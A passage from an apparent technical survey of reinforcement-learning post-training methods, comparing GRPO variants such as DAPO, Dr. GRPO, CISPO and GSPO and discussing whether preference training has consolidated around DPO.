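GRPO soon acquired variants of its own. Most of them change how much each token counts in an update. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and A the answer's advantage. GRPO, like PPO, maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

averaged first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers.

DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University in March 2025, raises the upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one from 1.2 (ε = 0.2) to 1.28. Under the lower limit, training doesn't reward raising a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012, which makes it hard for the model to explore unusual choices. DAPO also replaces groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because they provide no training signal.

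Dr. GRPO, from the same month, removes two divisions from GRPO's objective. One divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 100-token one, which can encourage long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes this average over tokens to reduce length bias, the same reason SimPO had added one.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model solves one problem in 8 of 16 attempts and another in only 1 of 16. The harder problem's advantages have a total size 48% as large as the easier one's with this division, compared with 23% without it. The division therefore gives relatively more weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

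Under GRPO, a model stops learning from a token with a positive advantage once the token's probability has risen past the clipping limit. Under CISPO, which MiniMax introduced in June 2025, the token's weight is limited but the model continues to learn from it, so rare words that redirect a line of reasoning still contribute to training.

GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team in July 2025, calculates one ratio for the whole answer:

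s = ( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )^(1/|y|)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the answer. If half the tokens have become 10% more likely and the other half 10% less likely, the individual ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, but s is about 0.995. GSPO is meant to help mixture-of-experts models in particular, because an update can send the same token through different subnetworks and change its probability abruptly.

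NVIDIA dealt with that instability without replacing GRPO. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it froze the part of the model that chooses the subnetworks. For Nemotron 3.5, it trained on each answer using the same subnetworks that had generated it, and calculated the final layer at higher precision. These two steps reduced the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them more than tenfold. NVIDIA also adopted DAPO's filter for overlong answers.

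### Consolidation or fragmentation

There is strong evidence that offline preference losses have consolidated around DPO. Released models rarely use a loss far from it, and most libraries offer little else. But these choices aren't independent. Five of the models in the table come from the Allen Institute or use its preference data, and developers may choose DPO simply because every tool that supports preference training includes it.

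The rest of the pipeline is still changing. Hugging Face writes of the field, "Post-training doesn't converge. It shifts". Between December 2025 and October 2026, NVIDIA dropped DPO, brought it back for one model, moved RLHF to a different point in the pipeline, and added distillation.

GRPO's variants may be repeating the history of DPO's, with many small modifications and few fair comparisons. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) used CISPO, a GRPO variant, to train NVIDIA's released model further on five sets of tasks written by experts. Their headline gains ranged from 4.5 to 13.8 points across twelve benchmarks. They compared each trained model with the starting model, so the gains show that the training as a whole worked but not that CISPO was better than GRPO. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the tasks.

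Unlike with the earlier DPO variants, developers can combine many of the changes to GRPO, as NVIDIA did with DAPO's filter, without adopting a whole new method. Developers' training methods may therefore have diverged less than the number of named variants suggests.
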